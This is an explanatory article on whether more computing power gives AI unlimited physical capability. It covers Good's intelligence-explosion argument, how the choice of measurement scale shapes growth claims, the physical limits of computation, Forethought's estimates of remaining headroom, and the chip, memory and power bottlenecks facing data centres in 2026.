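# Limits of intelligence: whether more computing power brings unlimited capability in the physical world

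## What it means for capability to have no limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing software, proving theorems and planning experiments. For more than a decade, developers have improved them largely by using more chips for longer. The debate over the limits of intelligence is about how far this can go. Some writers expect that a machine with enough computing power could reach almost any goal in the physical world, and soon. Others expect physics, mathematics, missing information or slow experiments to prevent this, or at least to slow progress to an ordinary pace. Computer scientists, physicists and economists have each studied part of the question using their own definitions, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

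### From electricity to physical change

Turning electricity into a new medicine takes four steps. First, chips use electricity to produce compute, the amount of calculation available, which engineers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Second, AI models turn compute into solved problems. Developers use some compute to train a model, and the trained model uses more, called inference compute, each time it works on a task. Third, solved problems become knowledge when combined with observations, since someone still has to find out whether a drug that looks good on paper harms the liver. Fourth, people with the necessary materials, machines and labour use that knowledge to change the physical world.

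Better algorithms let the same chips solve more problems. Researchers count this gain as if it were extra hardware and call the combined total effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, which the report rounds down to ten, or one order of magnitude.

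All of that growth is in inputs. Capability means what a system can get done on a stated set of tasks, measured on a stated scale, and more effective compute does not automatically increase it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the share of research tasks an AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Tadepalli reasonably doubts that quantity can always replace quality, since that would mean some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

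The later conversions need several inputs at once. Economists call inputs complementary when more of one is worth little without more of the other, as with drug designers and laboratories. The scarcest input is a bottleneck that limits the whole process, however much the others improve. Genewein and colleagues give two examples of bottlenecks that better chips can't remove. Experiments on living organisms or whole economies must run in real time because nobody can simulate these systems precisely enough, and building things takes time, energy and material.

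### Four different claims

People who argue about whether AI "has limits" may be defending or attacking any of these:

- Capability has a ceiling, a level that no further amount of compute can exceed.
- Capability has no ceiling, but returns diminish, so that each further unit of compute adds less than the one before.
- Capability has no ceiling, but the outside world limits how fast it can rise.
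- Capability grows without limit, and fast.

Chess has a ceiling, which is perfect play. In most other fields it is less clear where a ceiling would be, and there may be more than one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several at different levels. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments and would lose some games that favor its opponent. Progress could also stop well below that level, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. So showing that a perfect intelligence could do something does not show that actual machines will become able to do it.

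Diminishing returns may not seem like a limit while the input is growing. A chess program that considers ten possible moves at each turn must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six ahead. If its computing power grows tenfold every year, it can look one turn further ahead each year. Those steady gains end when its computing power stops growing. With a fixed amount of computing power, steep enough diminishing returns are hard to distinguish from an absolute limit.

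A limit on speed delays what a machine can achieve but does not cap what it can eventually achieve. If a trial must follow patients for five years, a more intelligent machine may choose a better drug to test and may need fewer trials, but it must still wait five years for the result. The three limits can also hold in different fields at the same time, so we can conclude little about other fields from a solved game or a stalled vaccine.

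### Good's argument for an explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, first clearly stated the claim of fast and unlimited growth in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord notes that the argument assumes the process repeats, with each machine building the next.

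Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might have an upper limit. Machines would then be useful for little more than retrieving information, translating and other work that needs only modest intelligence. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit exists. He used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything before in any science, not infinitely fast. One of the book's associate editors objected in a note that some problems might be so intractable that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. The note gave psychical research as an example, but the objection does not depend on it.

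The weak point in Good's 1965 argument is the word "better", which leaves open how much better each machine is than the last and how long each one takes to arrive. If the first machine's successor is better by one unit, the next by half a unit, the next by a quarter and so on, every machine designs a better one forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. If the gains are instead one, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total eventually passes every level, but it takes 12,367 generations to reach ten units. If every generation adds a full unit and needs a year of building and testing, growth is unlimited but stays at one unit a year. Good's premise is true in all three cases, but none of them is an explosion. An explosion requires either that the gains compound or that the feedback time (how long one round of improvement takes before its result can be used in the next) keeps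 shrinking. Ord's model of the feedback focuses mainly on the shrinking time.

### The shapes of growth

The table shows how five kinds of quantity respond as an input, or simply the passing of time, doubles and doubles again.

| Shape | Rule | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log₂ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Power law, exponent ½ | √x | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Linear | x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
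| Exponential | 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| S-shaped, ceiling 1,000 | 1,000 / (1 + 999/2ˣ) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 204 | 985 |

At each step, linear growth adds the same amount and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Under a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor, here about 1.4. Returns diminish if the exponent is below one and increase if it is above one. Many scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from compute, model size or data, are power laws. Logarithmic growth, the inverse of exponential growth, adds a fixed amount with each doubling of the input. A hyperbola, which the table leaves out, grows faster than even an exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and treats it as a sign that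 the model must fail before that date.

The S-curve causes the most trouble in practice because it starts out almost exponential. Its usual equation gives the speed of growth as kA − kA²/K, where A is the current level, k the growth rate and K the ceiling. The second term is negligible while A is much smaller than K. In the table, the S-curve and the exponential agree to within a few per cent up to the third column.

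The early part of a growth curve is weak evidence of whether or where growth will level off, as a dispute over AI progress shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the same data and puts the turning point at 6 June 2025. A simple S-curve turns at half its ceiling. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after that date, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of only a few hours. By May 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks had become too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

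That ceiling did not hold, but the wider warning from Ge and colleagues does. They also proved that several S-curves multiplied together, each starting as an earlier one flattens, can look like one long exponential until the last one flattens. METR concedes that when only the left side of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Such data can neither establish a ceiling nor rule one out.

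Part of the disagreement was over whether to fit the horizon or its logarithm. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the latest and largest values dominated their fit. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm, which gives every doubling the same weight.

### How the scale decides what "diminishing" means

Chess is a clear example. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' ratings rose linearly, by 37.6 points a year on the standard Elo scale, and a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more points. They concluded that linear improvement takes exponentially more computing power.

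Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. By convention, 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten. A gain of 37.6 points a year therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.24 every year, which is exponential progress. The 242 points that go with ten times the compute multiply the odds by four, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. Returns to compute still diminish on this scale, but much more gradually. Thompson and colleagues had contrasted their finding with the power law that economists usually assume, but for chess the contrast disappears when ratings are converted to odds. Their weather result, that ten times more compute improved three-day forecasts by a third of a degree, is harder to rescale in this way because a degree is a physical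 unit.

Reliability gives a more extreme case. Engineers often measure the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Ord observes that this number can go to infinity at a finite date without anything strange happening, because at that date the share of correct answers merely reaches 100%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the same relation for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and one error ruins the task, then the number of steps H it can complete with success rate s is

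H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s at one half, a step accuracy of 90% gives about 7 steps, 99% gives 69, and 99.9% gives 693. The task length grows about tenfold each time, though the first gain in accuracy is nine percentage points and the second is less than one. The formula is an idealisation that holds step accuracy constant. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models without a reasoning stage made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models still lasted many more steps than smaller ones that were equally accurate on the first step.

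Treating one such scale as capability itself can give startling results. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a seven-month doubling of the time horizon to mean that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right for the length of tasks. But under the formula of Sinha and colleagues, a model with 99% accuracy per step needs to reach only 99.999% to handle tasks a thousand times longer, so "1,000 times as capable" is a poor description of that improvement.

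Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can support the claim that progress is speeding up, or that one system is "twice as capable" as another. The first claim requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. The second also requires a true zero. Test scores have neither property. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Time horizons follow an exponential curve, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests, follows a nearly straight line. Lewis regards the two as essentially the same graph with the vertical axis stretched.

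Claims of acceleration also depend on the choice of scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of METR's horizon before looking for a speed-up. It found one on three of four measures, coinciding with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but none on the fourth, which tests models under tight restrictions. Epoch AI estimates the 2024 speed-up at 90% on the capabilities index and 40% on METR's measure. Agreement on the direction is some evidence of a real change, though Lewis suspects that the way people choose and design tests could have produced the same apparent speed-up on both measures.

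### What survives a change of scale

Stretching the scale used to measure capability does not change which of two systems does better on a given test. It also does not remove a ceiling set by a best possible result. Nobody can improve on perfect play in chess, whatever number a rating system assigns to it. Bottlenecks remain too, because an input that adds nothing on one scale adds nothing on any stretched version of it.

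Labels such as "linear", "exponential" and "diminishing" are informative only if the unit has a meaning of its own, because measuring the same thing differently can change the label. This is also true of "faster than exponential", since the logarithm of a quantity that grows that way may grow exponentially. Ord shows that growth to infinity by a fixed date depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity passes every level before that date, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that rises without bound whenever the quantity does. Mean time between failures and the percentage of correct answers are not related in this way, because the percentage can't exceed 100 however long the time between failures becomes. Ord suspects the same is true of effective compute and general ability, so unlimited compute might leave a system weak wherever no one can check its answers automatically.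 Tadepalli's "technology level" has no natural units, so he builds his conditions from ratios of growth rates, in which the arbitrary unit cancels.

Claims stated in physical units avoid most of this trouble. People who disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion still mean the same thing by joules per operation, tonnes of steel, the months a clinical trial lasts and the days between one model and its successor.

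## How much computing physics allows

Physicists have worked out how much any computer could do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. These limits depend on a few constants of nature, so they hold even for machines nobody has designed yet. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* brings most of these limits together and applies them to an imaginary one-kilogram computer.

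| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | heat ≥ kT ln 2 per bit erased | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Margolus–Levitin theorem | rate ≤ 2E/πħ | 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule |
| Bremermann's limit | rate ≤ mc²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram |
| Bekenstein bound | bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere |
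| Speed of light | delay ≥ d/c | 3.3 microseconds for each kilometre |

Here T is temperature, E energy, m mass, R the radius of the machine and d the distance a signal travels. The constants are the speed of light c, Boltzmann's constant k, which converts temperature into energy, and Planck's constant h, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The symbol ħ stands for h divided by 2π.

### The heat of erasing a bit

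In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that resetting a bit (a single 0 or 1) to 0 without keeping a record of its old value must release heat. The laws of motion never turn two different starting points into the same end point, so if a memory cell always ends at 0, the difference between its possible old values must be somewhere else. If it is not in another memory cell, it is in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, so at room temperature one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

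Ordinary logic operations often lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat it must release.

A colder computer needs less energy to erase a bit. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use the saved energy to pump the heat out to warmer surroundings. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat at a low temperature instead, but a surface at 30 kelvin radiates heat 10,000 times more slowly than it would at 300 kelvin (about room temperature).

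### Speed, memory and distance

In each step of a computation, some part of the machine has to change into a state clearly distinguishable from the one before. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for such a change. A machine with average energy E can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps a second, counting the steps of all its parts. The limit is the same whether one very fast gate has all the energy or a million slow gates share it. The machine holds this energy while it works and can in principle use it again for the next step, whereas Landauer's principle concerns energy lost as heat.

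In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, exactly a quarter of what the Margolus–Levitin theorem allows for the same mass. According to Lloyd, critics faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, among other things. That relation limits how quickly a system can change into a distinguishable state, though many physicists once thought it limited how quickly anyone could measure an energy. The Margolus–Levitin theorem supports a limit of roughly this size better than Bremermann's argument does.

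A system's memory depends on how many distinguishable states it has, since storing n bits requires 2ⁿ states. Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits the number of bits that a sphere of a given radius and energy can hold. Black holes reach this limit, while ordinary matter stays far below it.

The speed of light limits how well the parts of a large machine can work together. A signal takes at least 3.3 microseconds to cross a data centre one kilometre long, and in that time a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes more than 6,000 cycles. Extra size helps when the parts can work separately, but it slows a computation in which each step needs a result from the far end of the building.

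### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd's imaginary computer has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. With all its mass available as energy, it would hold 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To estimate its memory, Lloyd treated the litre as a box of radiation with that much energy and counted the possible states, which gave 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Laptops of the time managed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, 40 orders of magnitude fewer. If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, they would close that gap in about 250 years, though Lloyd thought the trend was highly unlikely to last.

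Nobody is going to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at 587 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which releases heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, the computer would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd also considered a less extreme version that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased a single bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Heat is therefore the limit that matters for computers that erase bits as they work, which includes practically every computer in use. A one-kilowatt machine working at Landauer's bound could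 erase about 3 × 10²³ bits a second, which is 27 orders of magnitude below the speed limit for a kilogram of matter.

Signal delay limits even a computer the size of a laptop. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit of Lloyd's first computer could flip about ten billion times. Most of its calculations would therefore have to run in parallel. Compressing the machine shortens the delay but leaves less room for memory. In the extreme case, it becomes a black hole with a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres and a memory of 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, and a signal travels around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. The black hole would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity to know whether it could compute anything.

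### Computing without erasing

Only computing steps that lose information must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done without such steps. In the 1950s John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first electronic computers, had mistakenly speculated that every logical operation must dissipate this much.

An AND gate loses information only because it discards its inputs, which the Toffoli gate keeps. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate a second time undoes the step. A long computation built this way leaves intermediate results in memory, and erasing them would dissipate at least the energy set by Landauer's principle. Bennett's solution, which takes more steps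 and more memory, was to copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards, returning the working memory to its blank state.

Engineers have built reversible electronic circuits, and Lloyd reports that they give off considerably less heat than conventional ones. Such circuits generally save energy by switching slowly, so a reversible computer would need more hardware to match a conventional one's speed. It would still have to erase its errors, so its minimum heat would depend on how often it makes them rather than on how much it calculates. A machine that needed one erasure in every million operations could in principle do a million times more operations per joule than one that erased a bit in every operation.

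### Forethought's estimate for chips and energy

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) applies these bounds to AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note. The paper measures the remaining room for improvement in orders of magnitude of effective compute and sets aside human constraints such as regulation.

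The limit for chips follows from the maximum of 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips in March 2025 achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is lower by a factor of three million, or roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adopts an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip can improve by only a factor of 200, or about two orders of magnitude.

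Ten erasures per operation is optimistic for any conventional circuit. Long multiplication of two 8-bit whole numbers produces 64 one-bit products before any adding begins, and an ordinary chip overwrites all of them. At 100 erasures per operation, the room for improvement shrinks from 6.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible chips could avoid erasing those intermediate bits and the final eight as well, so 6.5 is too low for them, though it is too high for conventional chips.

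The next factor is energy. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times the energy that the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output with collectors in space would multiply it by another billion, or nine more orders of magnitude.

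These energy figures are much further from what engineers can build than the chip figure is. The world uses an average of about 20 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is around a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Forethought labels this part "chip production" but derives it from energy alone, which assumes that the materials and factories for all those chips would follow. The speed of light also limits the use of the last nine orders of magnitude. A message takes more than 16 minutes to cross a ring of collectors as wide as Earth's orbit. Such a machine could work on an enormous number of separate problems, but it would be very slow at a single chain of reasoning that had to pass from one side to the other.

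### Testing the software estimate

The largest figure in the note, about 12 orders of magnitude for better software, comes from estimates of learning efficiency rather than from physics. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. It also assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, based on a step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were as useful in the model as in the brain, software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 for improvements beyond the brain, such as better data and learning algorithms, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

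The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with far less. The table repeats Forethought's calculation with 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP, with all other assumptions unchanged. All entries are orders of magnitude.

| Compute to train the model | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
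|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model and a human | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Software, full range | 9–15 | 6–12 | 5–11 |
| Software, midpoint | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Software and chips | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| With Earth-based energy as well | 23 | 20 | 19 |
| With all the Sun's energy as well | 32 | 29 | 28 |

The lower training figures cut the software estimate by three or four orders of magnitude, which is a large correction to that estimate but a modest one to the total. The ceiling stays the same because it depends on the least compute that could ever train a human-level learner, which Forethought's assumptions put between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰ FLOP regardless of what any company spends. A smaller training run means that the starting point is closer to the ceiling than Forethought supposed, so part of the progress it placed in the future may already have happened.

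The corrected figure could be too low because it rests on two assumptions. It assumes that Anthropic's numbers, which cover only its own models, also hold for OpenAI's GPT-6. It also assumes that today's model is equal to a person. If matching a person in every respect took a hundred times more compute with present methods, the gap would be four orders of magnitude instead of two. The brain figure is also uncertain, and if it were wrong by a factor of 100, the gap would shift by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

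The allowance of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain's efficiency is the weakest part. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, arrived at it by asking people where efficiency might improve and having them guess the size of each gain. The 40-page paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses this allowance in a detailed growth model. One critic complained that the paper's apparent rigour was out of proportion to the support for it, which seems fair. A current AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip could train a human-level learner in under two minutes at the middle of Forethought's range, or in a little over a day at the cautious end. Neither is impossible, but nobody has shown that learning can take so little computation.

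In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson, his colleague James Tillman questions one argument for such large gains, an estimate based on Chinchilla scaling. According to this scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best way to use more compute is to increase a language model's size and its training data roughly in proportion. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but only about 10⁹ seconds to learn. By this standard, it is far too big for its experience, and the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

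There are good reasons to doubt this estimate. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so the estimate applies the formula to a learner very unlike the language models that DeepMind measured. The formula also predicts how well a model guesses the next piece of text, which is a narrower skill than a person's. And the imaginary bee needs a million years of useful experience, which someone would have to find or generate. Accepting only the low end of Forethought's allowance leaves 6 orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) for software at 10²⁶ FLOP, while rejecting the allowance altogether leaves 2.

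### What a distant bound settles

Physics rules out unlimited computing from a fixed supply of energy, matter and space, so any growth projected to reach infinity must eventually slow. Forethought accepts this and adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit. Genewein and colleagues expect finite systems to slow down well short of a singularity.

But the existence of a limit doesn't mean that people are close to it, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out about limits on prediction. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Forethought's bound for chips that erase bits is about 600,000 times higher. Nothing in the physics of computing suggests that machines must stop improving near human ability.

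Distance from the bound is also a poor guide to how long growth can last, because the bound gives no information about which growth rate is realistic. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would take only 20 years to grow by 20 orders of magnitude. If it doubled each year, the same growth would take more than 66 years.

These limits also apply to compute, not capability. If Lloyd's first computer ran the chess program that considers ten moves at every turn, and examined one position per operation, it would examine about 10⁵⁸ positions in a year. That would let it search only 58 turns ahead, while a typical game between good players lasts about 80.

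## How fast data centres are growing, and what slows them

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as the success of ChatGPT sharply raised demand for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

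These figures measure an input, and on their own they tell us nothing about what the extra hardware buys.

Published growth rates also differ in what they count and when they start. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year covers the total computing power of AI chips since 2022, so it includes the rush of 2023. That total roughly tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales is also not the same as the 2.5-fold growth in spending that Genewein and colleagues used. Their figures imply that compute grows 3.75-fold a year. If it grew 2.5-fold instead, their estimate for effective compute would fall from about 11-fold a year to 7.5-fold.

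The number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing power. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues apply the nine-month doubling to the number of chips and get about 200 million by the end of 2028, up from 20 million in August 2026. If chips keep getting faster, far fewer would provide the same growth in computing power.

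### Capacity to run agents

Capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, has grown faster still. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the agent capacity of all chips sold to date had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak arithmetic speed had risen only 2.6-fold. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 and describes the standard task behind the estimate. An agent has already read 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reads about 1,000 more with each request. For each new token it writes, the chips must fetch stored results for everything it has read, so capacity depends on the size and speed of the memory and on the links between chips, as well as on arithmetic speed. On this task one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight H200s, the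 older chips it replaces. Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, supplies about 73% of all agent capacity but only half of peak arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold if the additions to it grow only 3.3-fold. Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, has about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, whereas the previous step brought an eightfold improvement. The index measures potential capacity, and real software may fall well short of it. When Epoch AI checked the index against a working model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half the predicted load.

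### Counting chips from the outside

Chip companies do not publish full sales figures, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from reported revenue, prices, analysts' work and occasional disclosures. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by peak speed, so a million TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Most of the 90% ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon's Trainium chips the least. The count covers chips that buyers have received, some of which are not yet installed in a data centre.

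At 2.5-fold growth a year, an error of a factor of 1.5 in the total equals only about five months of growth. If every year's total is wrong by the same factor, the error does not change the growth rate.

To estimate the power of a data centre, Epoch AI studies satellite images, permits and company statements. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it often infers the power from the cooling equipment visible from above, which is less reliable. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% at peak.

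In September 2026 the largest operating data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that San Diego uses on average. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts. The two sites differ by only 10%, much less than the usual error in such estimates, so their order is uncertain. But the record capacity has clearly grown, doubling about every ten months since mid-2024.

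### Budgets and cash

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That makes about $740 billion, 80% more than the year before, though not all of it goes to AI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) quotes a similar Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for these four companies and Oracle.

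The same five companies have made larger commitments for later years. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total is not comparable to a yearly budget, because it includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

The Next Web reported that the boom had pushed free cash flow below zero at Alphabet and Meta, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up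 from 0.7% before the boom.

### Why memory was the bottleneck in 2026

A data centre needs electricity, chips and money. Chips were the scarcest of the three in 2026, and the supply of memory limited the supply of chips.

Electricity has been a serious obstacle, but mostly a local one. A one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site uses as much as about a million American homes, and land without a grid connection and permits can't replace a site that has them. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025, by one count in the Hindustan Times article *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Developers increasingly generate their own power to avoid waiting for the grid. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis,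 counts power among the main bottlenecks but, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expects the United States to succeed in expanding it.

Ivan Chiam, another SemiAnalysis researcher, said in spring 2026 that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. This is the best evidence that chips were scarcer than power, because if power had been the tighter limit, finished chips would have sat unused for lack of powered sites. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, had also risen by around 30% since November 2025, but this is weaker evidence because a shortage of powered sites would have raised it too.

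An AI chip needs logic to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and packaging to join the two with short, dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the shortage moved from packaging to memory. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then raised its packaging capacity from about 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000 within a year, and the shortage eased. Memory became the next bottleneck, and all three main suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026. Epoch AI expected this shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers.

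Logic was easier to get because smartphone and computer makers use it too, and AI companies could outbid them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Logic will probably become harder to get, because Nvidia's Rubin chips need a newer manufacturing process with less spare capacity. Patel expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits.

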